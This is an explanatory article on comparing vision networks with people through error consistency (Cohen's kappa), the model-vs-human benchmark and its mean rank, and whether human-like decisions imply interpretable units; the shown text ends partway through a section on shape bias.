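# Measuring how human-like a vision model's decisions are, and what that says about its interpretability

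## Human-like decisions and interpretable networks: the terms and the hypothesis

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as car, dog or chair. The most accurate classifiers are artificial neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of example pictures. Researchers can compare a network with people by giving both the same pictures and measuring accuracy, the share each labels correctly. On ordinary photographs, the two now hardly differ in accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports about 96% for both people and standard networks on photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection used to train and test classifiers. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers therefore also examine whether networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Some of them hope that a network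 that decides as people do will also have internal parts that people can understand.

### From picture to decision

A photograph enters a vision network as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, and each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, which researchers commonly treat as one unit. A feature is a property of the picture that a unit responds to, such as a wheel, a curved edge or a patch of fur, though some features correspond to a pattern across many units. *Zoom In*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes how a network detects a car by combining features for wheels and windows, and a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

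With the parked car as input, the wheel and window units would be strongly active and the fur units hardly at all. A picture's representation in a layer is the set of activations it produces there. The last step, called the read-out, turns the final representation into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's decision. The mechanism consists of the features and the computations that lead from them to the decision.

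Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish soft predictions, which are a model's scores for every category, from hard predictions, which are only the top-scoring category. People in experiments usually give just one category, chosen from a short list. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The networks had learned 1,000 narrower categories, so the researchers averaged a network's probabilities for all the breeds of dog, for example, to get its probability for "dog".

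### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose three classifiers label the same ten pictures, with a tick for a right answer and a cross for a wrong one.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Classifier B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Classifier C | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

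All three score 80%, but A and C make exactly the same mistakes, none of which B makes. If pictures 1 and 2 are blurred and pictures 9 and 10 are line drawings, A and C may depend on fine detail, and B on something a drawing lacks. Accuracy doesn't show these differences, so researchers measure shared mistakes with error consistency, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the two accuracies.

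Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a decision rule, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs, from a strategy, which is the algorithm that carries out the mapping. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, are different algorithms that return the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the lists could not tell which algorithm had run. Similar errors are therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

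The choice of pictures matters because a classifier that is right 96% of the time leaves few mistakes to compare, and ordinary photographs can hide differences in the features that people and networks use. A normal photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that relies on fur and a person who relies on the outline will give the same answer. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, warn that this correlation between shape and texture may mask how far people and networks depend on different features. Experimenters therefore use out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are unlike those in a model's training set, such as blurred or noisy photographs, line drawings, black silhouettes, or a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

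### Similar decisions, similar representations, understandable parts

Two systems can make similar decisions. They can also have similar representations, meaning that they arrange the same pictures in the same way internally. And a network can have parts that people understand. It is easy to assume that one of these claims implies another, and theorists have most closely examined the inference from similar decisions to similar representations.

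A network turns a picture into a representation *h*, and a read-out *g* turns that representation into the output *g(h)*. If two networks have the same read-out but give different outputs for a picture, their representations of it must differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore call perfect behavioural alignment a necessary condition of perfect representational alignment for a fixed read-out. Matching outputs do not guarantee matching representations, because a read-out discards information. Suppose *g* answers "car" whenever the activation for wheels plus the activation for windows exceeds 1. One network represents a picture with activations of 0.9 for wheels and 0.4 for windows, and another with 0.4 for wheels and 0.9 for windows. Both sums are 1.3, so both networks answer "car", although wheels contributed more to the sum in the first network and windows contributed more in the second.

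Even the necessary condition is weaker when a person is compared with a network, because the brain and the network don't share a read-out. When their answers differ, the cause may be the representation, the read-out or both.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much hidden representations can vary when networks produce the same outputs. They used two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for proofs. Such a network's output is *W₂W₁x*, where *x* is the input, *W₁* and *W₂* are weight matrices, and *h = W₁x* is the hidden representation. For any invertible square matrix *Q*, replacing *W₁* with *QW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂Q⁻¹* changes the hidden representation to *Qh* but leaves every output the same, because *Q⁻¹* and *Q* cancel. The researchers used this kind of freedom to build a network that solved a task about the place of items in a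 hierarchy while its hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also found that the same representations can support different functions.

The elephant is an extreme case, and Braun and colleagues show what rules it out. For the solutions to a task with the smallest weights, the training data completely determine the pairwise similarities between representations. Robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such task-specific representations, but robustness to noise in the input and low error on new data do not. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations suggest that the principles persist in nonlinear ones. How much freedom remains in the representations of a large vision model is still an empirical question.

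How much two networks' agreement implies about their representations also depends on how much detail the task requires. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similarity of representations as the limiting case of similarity of function, where the task is to reconstruct the entire input. Two networks that agree on 16 broad categories need to retain only the information that distinguishes those categories, so they may differ in whether they keep other details, such as a dog's breed or the lawn behind it.

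Similar representations do not guarantee understandable units. A layer might have one unit for wheels and one for windows, each at 1 if the thing is present and at 0 if it is absent. A car then gives (1, 1), a bicycle (1, 0) and a house (0, 1). Rotating this representation by 45 degrees makes one unit compute (wheels + windows)/√2 and the other (windows − wheels)/√2. The car moves to (1.41, 0), the bicycle to (0.71, −0.71) and the house to (0.71, 0.71). Every distance between two pictures stays the same, and a read-out that undoes the rotation gives the same decisions. Klabunde and colleagues explain that many measures of representational similarity are designed to ignore rotations, among other changes. But a person who inspects single units no longer finds one for wheels. The unit in its place responds equally to bicycles and houses, and most strongly to cars.

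### What it takes to call a part interpretable

Experimenters measure interpretability, in the sense used here, by testing people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants example images that explain a unit's behaviour and asked which of two other images activates the unit more strongly. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing yields 0.5. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to click on where a feature occurs in a new image, or to describe in words what the feature represents.

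Some methods of grading a unit take less work than tests on people. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares the regions where a unit is active with regions that annotators have labelled with concepts, and counts the units that match a concept. Colin and colleagues object that the result depends on the vocabulary of labels, and that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being understandable. The objection seems right, because a unit might respond to something that everybody easily recognises but nobody thought to label. Tests on people are also limited, because a unit's score depends on the explanation the participants receive. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they studied may already be interpretable with a better explanation method that no one has found yet.

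All of these tests concern individual parts of a network, so high interpretability scores for every unit would still leave the network's computation unexplained. FAR.AI's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes features, the weights that connect them, and circuits, which are combinations of both. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a concept in a network from finding a procedure. Suppose a person perfectly understands the wheel unit and the window unit from the earlier example. One network answers "car" when the two activations sum to more than 1, and another does so when they sum to more than 0.5. The second network would call a bicycle, at (1, 0), a car, but the first would not. The person could not have predicted this difference from understanding each unit separately.

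### The hypothesis and its weak points

Zimmermann and colleagues state the link between human-like decisions and interpretability as a conjecture, in two sentences of their introduction. Written out in full, with one step that they leave implicit, the argument runs:

1. The network's decisions resemble people's decisions.
2. They do so because the network relies on the image features on which people rely.
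3. People can recognise those features when they see examples of them.
4. So people should find the network's units easier to interpret than those of a network with less human-like decisions.

The opening claim generalizes from a score on one set of pictures to an overall resemblance between the model's decisions and people's. If the set contains only ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture always indicate the same object, the resemblance may disappear on pictures where they indicate different objects.

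The word "because" is harder to justify. Shared features would explain shared mistakes, but so would the difficulty of the images. A car almost lost in fog is hard for any classifier, whatever features it uses, so if a person and a network both miss it, that shows only that the image is hard. The sorting programs and the elephant are stronger examples of the same problem, since even complete agreement in output leaves the inner workings unknown.

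The assumption that people recognise the features they rely on may be the least secure of all. A person can recognise a dog without recognising the intermediate properties their visual system uses to do so. Neuroscientists learned what individual cells in the visual cortex of cats respond to by recording from them, and nobody had found this out by introspection. On the network's side, Colin and colleagues point out that a model can attend to the same regions of an image as people do and still encode what is there in features that people cannot make sense of.

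Finally, the conclusion is about units, and it follows only if each feature is encoded in a single unit. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They defend it by noting that their participants did better than chance, but concede that this does not rule out other ways of coding. The main alternative is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by having features share units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A network could then rely on exactly the features people use and still have units that are hard to interpret individually. Superposition is also a separate reason to expect clearer units in larger networks, because having more units reduces the need for sharing. Colin and colleagues avoid the assumption by testing features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active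 entries from a large dictionary.

If every step holds, networks with more human-like decisions should get higher interpretability scores. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for that pattern in nine networks and did not find it. This suggests that at least one step fails, but it doesn't show which.

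## Error consistency: counting shared mistakes

Testing that argument requires a measure of how closely a network's decisions resemble a person's. The usual choice is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) call it the standard metric for this purpose and note its use in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their likeness to primate vision.

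### The origin of the measure

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive and report. In the 1960s David Green, who worked on hearing, argued that the field should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He called this "molecular" psychophysics, and contrasted it with a "molar" approach that uses totals and averages. Suppose a listener detects a faint tone in 75% of trials. Many models of hearing could reproduce the 75%, but far fewer could predict which trials the listener would miss. Green expected accuracy to stop being a good criterion once models of perception became more advanced, and Geirhos and colleagues thought image classifiers had reached that point.

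Most earlier comparisons of networks with people were molar in Green's sense. A common tool was the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to images from each category. Two classifiers can have identical confusion matrices and still fail on different photographs of dogs. Some researchers had compared errors image by image, but only after averaging over participants, and one of their measures automatically rose with accuracy.

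Geirhos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to remove the effect of accuracy. Kappa, which dates from 1960, measures agreement between two raters, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients. It usually compares the raters' labels, but error consistency compares only whether each label was right. The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, because pictures that both classifiers get right also count as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues kept the name because accurate classifiers make few errors, and those few are the most informative trials.

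### Deriving kappa

Suppose a person and a model label the same 160 images. The person gets 80% right and the model 70%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 112 | 48 | 160 |

The observed agreement, or observed consistency, is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Here it is (96 + 16)/160 = 0.70.

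That sounds high, but two fairly accurate classifiers will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If the first classifier is right with probability *p₁* and the second, independently, with probability *p₂*, then both are right with probability *p₁p₂* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*). The expected agreement is the sum:

expected = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

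In the example this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The person and the model therefore agree on 8 percentage points more of the images than chance predicts. The most they could have gained over chance is 1 − 0.62, or 38 points. Kappa is the gain as a fraction of that maximum:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 0 means that the two agree as often as independent classifiers would, 1 means that they agree on every image, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different images. In this example, chance predicts agreement on 99 of the 160 images and the two agree on 112, so the score depends on a difference of about 13 images.

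Although kappa corrects for accuracy, accuracy still limits the values it can take. The person got 128 images right and the model only 112, so they must disagree on at least 16. In the best case, everything the model gets right is also right for the person, and the observed agreement is 0.90. In the worst case, the person's 32 mistakes all fall on images that the model gets right. Then 80 images remain that both get right and none that both get wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.50. In general:

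|*p₁* + *p₂* − 1| ≤ observed ≤ 1 − |*p₁* − *p₂*|

Observed agreement of 0.50 gives a kappa of about −0.32, and 0.90 gives about 0.74. A person and a model with these accuracies cannot score outside that range. Kappa can reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. The upper limit falls quickly as the accuracies move apart, and in the 2020 experiments they were often very far apart.

### Sixteen networks and four kinds of picture

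Geirhos and colleagues reused pictures and human answers from two earlier experiments. Ten people had labelled three sets of altered pictures. The first set had 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, as in the cat with elephant skin. The researchers counted the shape's category as the right answer. The second had 160 edge images, line drawings that an edge-detection program had made from photographs, and the third had 160 black silhouettes. For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary colour photographs from ImageNet, with answers from two people.

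The networks were the sixteen pretrained classifiers that came with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. They ranged from AlexNet (2012) to the 201-layer DenseNet-201. All had been trained on ImageNet photographs, so the altered pictures were out-of-distribution for them. The researchers defended using such pictures by comparing them to the bars of light used in neuroscience, which don't occur in nature but helped reveal what cells in the visual system respond to.

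The table gives average accuracies and the average kappa for pairs of people and pairs of networks. The last column shows roughly how high kappa between a typical person and a typical network could have been, based on the upper limit derived above and the unrounded average accuracies.

| Pictures | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, networks | Kappa, two people | Kappa, two networks | Highest possible kappa, person and network |
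|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Edges | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1 |

(For silhouettes, the text of the study gives the networks' average accuracy as 0.54, but the sixteen scores in its supplement average 0.45.)

Kappa between people and networks was close to zero on the cue-conflict and edge images. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and 0.080 for the much older AlexNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not have higher kappa on either set. On silhouettes, kappa was higher for more accurate networks, and ImageNet accuracy accounted for about a quarter of its variation. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks made errors that were less human-like.

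On all four sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did, which Geirhos and colleagues had not expected. Networks from the same design family agreed somewhat more on average, but the highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. This matters to engineers who combine networks by voting, because a vote corrects few mistakes if all the networks make the same ones. It is also a puzzle for anyone who hopes to infer mechanisms from behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues cite other studies in which copies of a single network, trained from different random starting values, often differed substantially inside. They leave open why networks built so differently behave so similarly.

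They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain. It is recurrent, meaning that activity passes through the same layers repeatedly, rather than once as in an ordinary convolutional network. Its developers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the series of brain areas that supports object recognition, partly because its activations predicted the firing of neurons in primates well. Each network was right on 18% of the cue-conflict images, so differences in accuracy could not explain differences in kappa. CORnet-S's kappa with people was 0.066, practically the same as ResNet-50's, while its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Although CORnet-S was good at predicting neurons, its mistakes were much more consistent with those of an ordinary network than with people's.

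These results describe standard networks from 2020 and earlier. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found that vision transformers, which learn which parts of a picture to combine, had a higher kappa with people than a ResNet did. By February 2022, the gap between human and machine vision was starting to narrow, according to Geirhos's *Do machines see like humans?* (2022).

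### From mistakes to strategies

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the sixteen networks very likely use different strategies. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy would tend to fail on the same inputs, so systems that fail on different inputs do not share a strategy. But systems that fail on the same inputs may still use different strategies, as their own example of the sorting programs illustrates. Their claim that the networks seem to use fairly similar strategies, which they base on a high kappa, is therefore at most a plausible guess.

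The last column of the table shows a weakness in the negative conclusion too. On cue-conflict images, a typical network could not have scored much above 0.12 with a typical person, so ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of what was attainable. On edges, almost any pattern of mistakes would have produced a kappa near zero. People's accuracies were much closer to one another, so the kappas of 0.33 and 0.32 for pairs of people were not limited in this way. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa has to be low when accuracies differ this much, and that this gives comparisons between people an advantage.

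A person who recognises 87% of line drawings and a network that recognises 23% still plainly process them differently. But accuracy alone shows that, and kappa adds very little on these two sets. The gap between networks and people was smaller on the silhouettes, which left more room for agreement. This is what we would expect if limited room for agreement explains part of the gap.

On ordinary photographs, people and networks were equally accurate, so the restriction doesn't apply. Geirhos and colleagues report that the difference between people and networks remained, which makes this the better evidence for different strategies. The evidence is still limited, because the human reference value of 0.37 comes from one pair of people, and at 96% accuracy each additional shared mistake changes kappa a lot. If two classifiers label 160 photographs and each makes 6 mistakes, kappa is −0.04 when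 they share none, 0.13 when they share one and 0.31 when they share two. Klein and colleagues later recalculated kappa on a larger set of experiments, with confidence intervals, and found that the general difference between people and machines remained.

In the supplement to the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of stylised pictures, in which texture is a poor guide to the object. Such training raises a network's shape bias, the share of its decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Kappa with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.07 at a shape bias of 21% to 0.10 at 35% and 0.20 at 81%. The researchers took this as a sign that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors. They may be right, but a network that follows shape more often is also correct more often on these images, and this alone raises the highest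 kappa it can reach.

### Agreement because some pictures are hard

The formula for expected agreement treats every image as equally likely to produce a mistake. Real images differ in difficulty, so two classifiers can agree more than the formula predicts even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each classifier gets 90% right on the easy half of the images and 30% right on the hard half, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Both have an overall accuracy of 60%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.52. But they agree on 82% of the easy images and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48, about 0.38. That is higher than the value for two people on three of the four sets in the table, even though the classifiers share no strategy beyond whatever makes the hard images hard for both.

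In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), including all three researchers from the 2020 study, investigated whether something like this explains the agreement between networks. They trained variants of a small network, ResNet-18, each with one change, such as a different architecture, order of training pictures or set of random starting values. Kappa with the original network was around 0.7 for every variant, and replacing the architecture made no more difference than allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations.

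They then examined eleven published networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and one trained on captioned pictures. Of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning at least ten of the eleven networks got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning at least ten got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for studying how the networks differed. When the researchers recalculated kappa on these photographs alone, it fell sharply, and for many pairs of networks it came close to zero.

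Part of that fall follows from the procedure. Any two networks usually agree on a photograph when nearly all the networks do, so removing such photographs lowers the observed agreement of almost every pair. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that two networks could still have agreed on the remaining photographs, and truly interchangeable networks would have left very few of those. The experiment does show that networks can have a high kappa and still differ greatly on images of moderate difficulty. However, it used ordinary photographs, and the researchers only suggest that silhouettes or line drawings might contain the same mixture of trivial and impossible cases.

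A moderate kappa between a person and a network is therefore weak evidence that they use the same features. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to check whether they still share mistakes when the pictures are about equally hard.

### What the score leaves out

With sixteen categories, a classifier can give fifteen wrong labels for each picture, and kappa treats them all the same. If a person calls a car a truck and a network calls it a dog, kappa counts the picture as full agreement because both were wrong. Tuli and colleagues suggest that mistaking a car for a truck is more human-like than mistaking it for a dog. Ignoring the wrong labels affected their own comparison, since the ResNet came out closer to people than the vision transformers when they used a measure that included those labels.

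Kappa also doesn't account for confidence, because it uses only hard predictions. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99, even though a tiny change to the picture might reverse the first decision but not the second.

Kappa is also 0 when one classifier makes no mistakes, even if the other is right 99% of the time. If the first classifier is always right, it agrees with the second exactly when the second is right, so the observed agreement is *p₂*. The expected agreement is 1 × *p₂* + 0 × (1 − *p₂*), which is also *p₂*, so the pair gets the same score as two unrelated classifiers. A classifier that is always wrong gets 0 by the same reasoning. If both are always right, expected agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so kappa is undefined. Klein and colleagues prove the result for one perfect classifier and warn that it can make estimates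 unstable when accuracy is very high or very low, particularly with few trials. To avoid these problems, Geirhos and colleagues had required that both classifiers make some errors and that neither simply guess.

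## The model-vs-human benchmark and its mean rank

Kappa compares two classifiers on one set of pictures, and a network can score well on silhouettes and badly on line drawings. To claim that one network generally decides more like people than another, researchers need many kinds of picture and a rule for combining the scores. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) provides both in a benchmark called model-vs-human. Its summary figure is the mean rank, which Zimmermann and colleagues later compared with the interpretability of single units.

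### Seventeen sets of altered pictures

By 2021, machine-learning researchers had many datasets of altered images for testing networks, but most lacked human responses. Those responses matter little for ordinary photographs, which people label almost perfectly. But people may be less accurate on a photograph at 5% contrast, so the benchmark needed human data too.

Five of the 17 sets each contain a single kind of alteration: sketches, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and the line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images from the 2020 study. The pictures for the other twelve come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). They include greyscale, false-colour and rotated photographs, photographs with low contrast, blur or random noise, and three distortions from a toolbox called Eidolon. Most of the distortions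 come in several strengths, or conditions. Contrast, for example, has eight, from 100% down to 1%.

The variety matters because a network can learn to handle one distortion and still fail on a similar one. In the 2018 study, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on uniform noise, which makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two kinds of noise look similar to people, but the network did no better than chance.

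The 2018 study also collected human answers, but different participants saw different pictures. Those data are good enough to compare accuracies but not mistakes, because kappa requires both classifiers to label the same images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated all twelve experiments, showing everyone the same pictures, cropped to the size the networks receive.

Four people took part in each repeated experiment, and between five and ten in each of the others. In total, 90 observers completed 85,120 trials. The researchers tested a few people on many trials in a laboratory, rather than a large crowd online, so that they could control the timing to the millisecond, calibrate the monitor, fix the viewing distance and keep participants from doing other things. The drawback is that the human reference for most distortions is based on only four people.

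### Giving people and networks the same task

People asked to name an object usually say "dog" rather than "German shepherd", and few know the names of a hundred breeds. Participants therefore chose among 16 everyday categories: five animals (such as dogs and bears), five vehicles (such as cars and boats) and six household objects (such as chairs and ovens). The researchers found the ImageNet labels in each category using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. The 16 categories cover 227 of the 1,000 labels, and the researchers ignored a network's probabilities for the rest.

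The remaining probabilities still have to be combined into one answer out of 16 categories. In 2018 the researchers added up the probabilities within each category, which favours categories with many labels. Suppose 110 labels are breeds of dog and two are kinds of elephant, and a network gives the dog labels a total probability of 0.44 and the elephant labels a total of 0.10. The answer using sums is "dog". The 2021 benchmark uses the average instead, which is 0.004 for dogs and 0.05 for elephants, so the answer is "elephant".

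The average is the better choice because of what the network learned in training. ImageNet has roughly the same number of pictures for each label, so in this example the network saw 55 times as many dogs as elephants, and its probabilities reflect that. In the experiment, dogs and elephants are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the correction is to divide each category's total by its number of labels, *n*:

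score of a category = (1/*n*) × (sum of the probabilities of its labels)

The researchers chose not to retrain each network's last layer to give 16 answers, because retraining involves many choices that might bias the comparison, and because the last layer of one small network, ShuffleNet, contains more than half of that network's adjustable numbers.

In most of the networks, activity passes through the layers once, whereas the brain has many connections that carry signals back to earlier areas. To compensate for this difference, participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. People can recognise an object in less time than that, probably with little help from those connections. A mask of random noise followed immediately, to disrupt further processing of the picture. In the 2018 protocol, which the benchmark closely follows, participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of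 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so the benchmark's "human accuracy" is only their accuracy after a brief view.

### The 52 models

The researchers tested 24 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training pictures, and 28 models that differed from them in training objective, architecture or amount of data.

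Eight of these were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels. Five had undergone varying degrees of adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. Five were vision transformers. The models with the most data included six BiT-M models, trained on 14 million images, and two SWSL models, trained on 940 million. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images labeled by a network. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with text from the web.

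### Three measures and the order of averaging

The benchmark's simplest measure, accuracy difference, is the average of

(person's accuracy − model's accuracy)²

The measure gives 0.01 when a person scores 80% and a model scores 70%, and also when the model scores 90%. It therefore counts a model that outperforms people as just as unlike them as one that falls equally far behind. Even a model that exactly matches the human average doesn't get a perfect score if people differ among themselves. For example, if one person scores 70% and another 90%, a model at 80% gets 0.01.

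The other two measures compare answers image by image: observed consistency, the uncorrected share of agreement, and error consistency, or kappa.

The researchers calculate each measure separately for every person and every strength of distortion. They average over the strengths, then over the people, then over the 17 sets. They leave out the mildest strength of each distortion, because it is too close to an ordinary photograph, and any strength at which people's average accuracy is below 20%, because people are mostly guessing. For the contrast distortion, this leaves five levels, from 50% to 5%.

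Calculating kappa before averaging avoids the problem in the earlier example, where mixing easy and hard images gave two classifiers with otherwise independent mistakes a kappa of 0.38. If the easy and hard halves were two levels of contrast, kappa would be 0 at each level, and so would the average. This doesn't help when images at the same contrast differ in difficulty, and it means that many of the kappas come from only about 160 images.

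The final step weights every set equally, so the 160 silhouettes count as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images. Each silhouette therefore influences the result eight times as much as each cue-conflict image.

### The mean rank and what it hides

The researchers rank the models on each of the three measures, and a model's mean rank is the average of its three positions. CLIP came first for accuracy difference, second for observed consistency and first for error consistency, so its mean rank was (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or 1.33, the best of the 52 models. The table shows some of the scores from 2021. It includes accuracy for comparison, but accuracy is not used directly in the mean rank.

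| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy difference | Observed consistency | Error consistency | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.023 | 0.758 | 0.281 | 1.33 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 0.698 | 0.028 | 0.752 | 0.237 | 4.00 |
| Large vision transformer | 1 million | 0.706 | 0.033 | 0.738 | 0.222 | 6.67 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 0.733 | 0.035 | 0.744 | 0.206 | 9.67 |
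| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.041 | 0.727 | 0.211 | 11.67 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.040 | 0.764 | 0.169 | 18.00 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1 million | 0.501 | 0.087 | 0.649 | 0.240 | 27.00 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.559 | 0.087 | 0.665 | 0.208 | 28.67 |

Noisy Student ranked eighth for accuracy difference, first for observed consistency and 45th for error consistency. Its mean rank of 18.00, taken alone, would suggest that the model is fairly human-like in every respect.

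Observed consistency strongly favors accurate networks. *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives people's average accuracy on the benchmark as 0.72. If mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would agree with a network as accurate as Noisy Student on about 65% of images, and with one as accurate as ResNet-50 on about 53%. This calculation is rough because accuracies vary from set to set, but the 12-point gap is larger than the actual 10-point gap between the two networks' observed consistency. Accuracy difference also depends only on accuracy, so just one of the three measures corrects for it.

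Ranks also discard the size of the differences between models. CLIP's kappa was 0.029 higher than the runner-up's, which put it one place ahead. Further down, 28 of the 52 models had kappas between 0.17 and 0.21, so a difference of 0.04 could separate two models by more than 20 places.

A model's mean rank also depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose model A beats model B on accuracy difference and observed consistency but loses on error consistency. A ranks 1, 1 and 2, and B ranks 2, 2 and 1, so A has the better mean rank. If we add models C and D, which rank below both on the first two measures and between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same, so B now has the better mean rank.

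| Model | Accuracy difference | Observed consistency | Error consistency | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.035 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.67 | 0.23 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 0.090 | 0.65 | 0.22 | – | 3.67 |

A drops from second to fourth on error consistency while B keeps all its positions, so B now leads, even though neither model's scores have changed. Models like C and D exist. For example, the ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training was poor on the first two measures and among the best on the third.

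Mean ranks also changed when models were added to the list on the project page of *modelvshuman*, the software for running the benchmark. In 2021, a BiT-M model based on ResNet-50 had a mean rank of 9.33, slightly ahead of the large vision transformer with 14 million training images, at 9.67. After several versions of ViT-22B, a much larger vision transformer, were added, both had a mean rank of 12, although their scores were the same as before. One ViT-22B version had an observed consistency of 0.739, between the older transformer's 0.744 and the BiT-M model's 0.726, so it moved only the BiT-M model down on that measure. The additions also changed CLIP's mean rank from 1.33 to 3. Mean ranks from different versions of the list are therefore not comparable, and the three scores are a better way to tell whether a model has become more human-like.

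### Shape bias and the answers it leaves out

Shape bias is measured on one of the benchmark's 17 sets, the cue-conflict images, but is not part of the mean rank. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created these images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture. Networks do badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but perhaps only because such pictures look so unlike photographs. The researchers therefore wanted pictures with more natural image statistics, in which shape and texture matched different objects.

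Style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another, was used to make five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. Shape and texture belong to the same category in 80 of these 1,280 images and conflict in the other 1,200. Four standard networks had labelled all the source pictures correctly, so each could recognise a texture on its own even if it did not give the texture's category for the combined image. Participants received neutral instructions to click on the category they saw, and were told there was no right or wrong answer.

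Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

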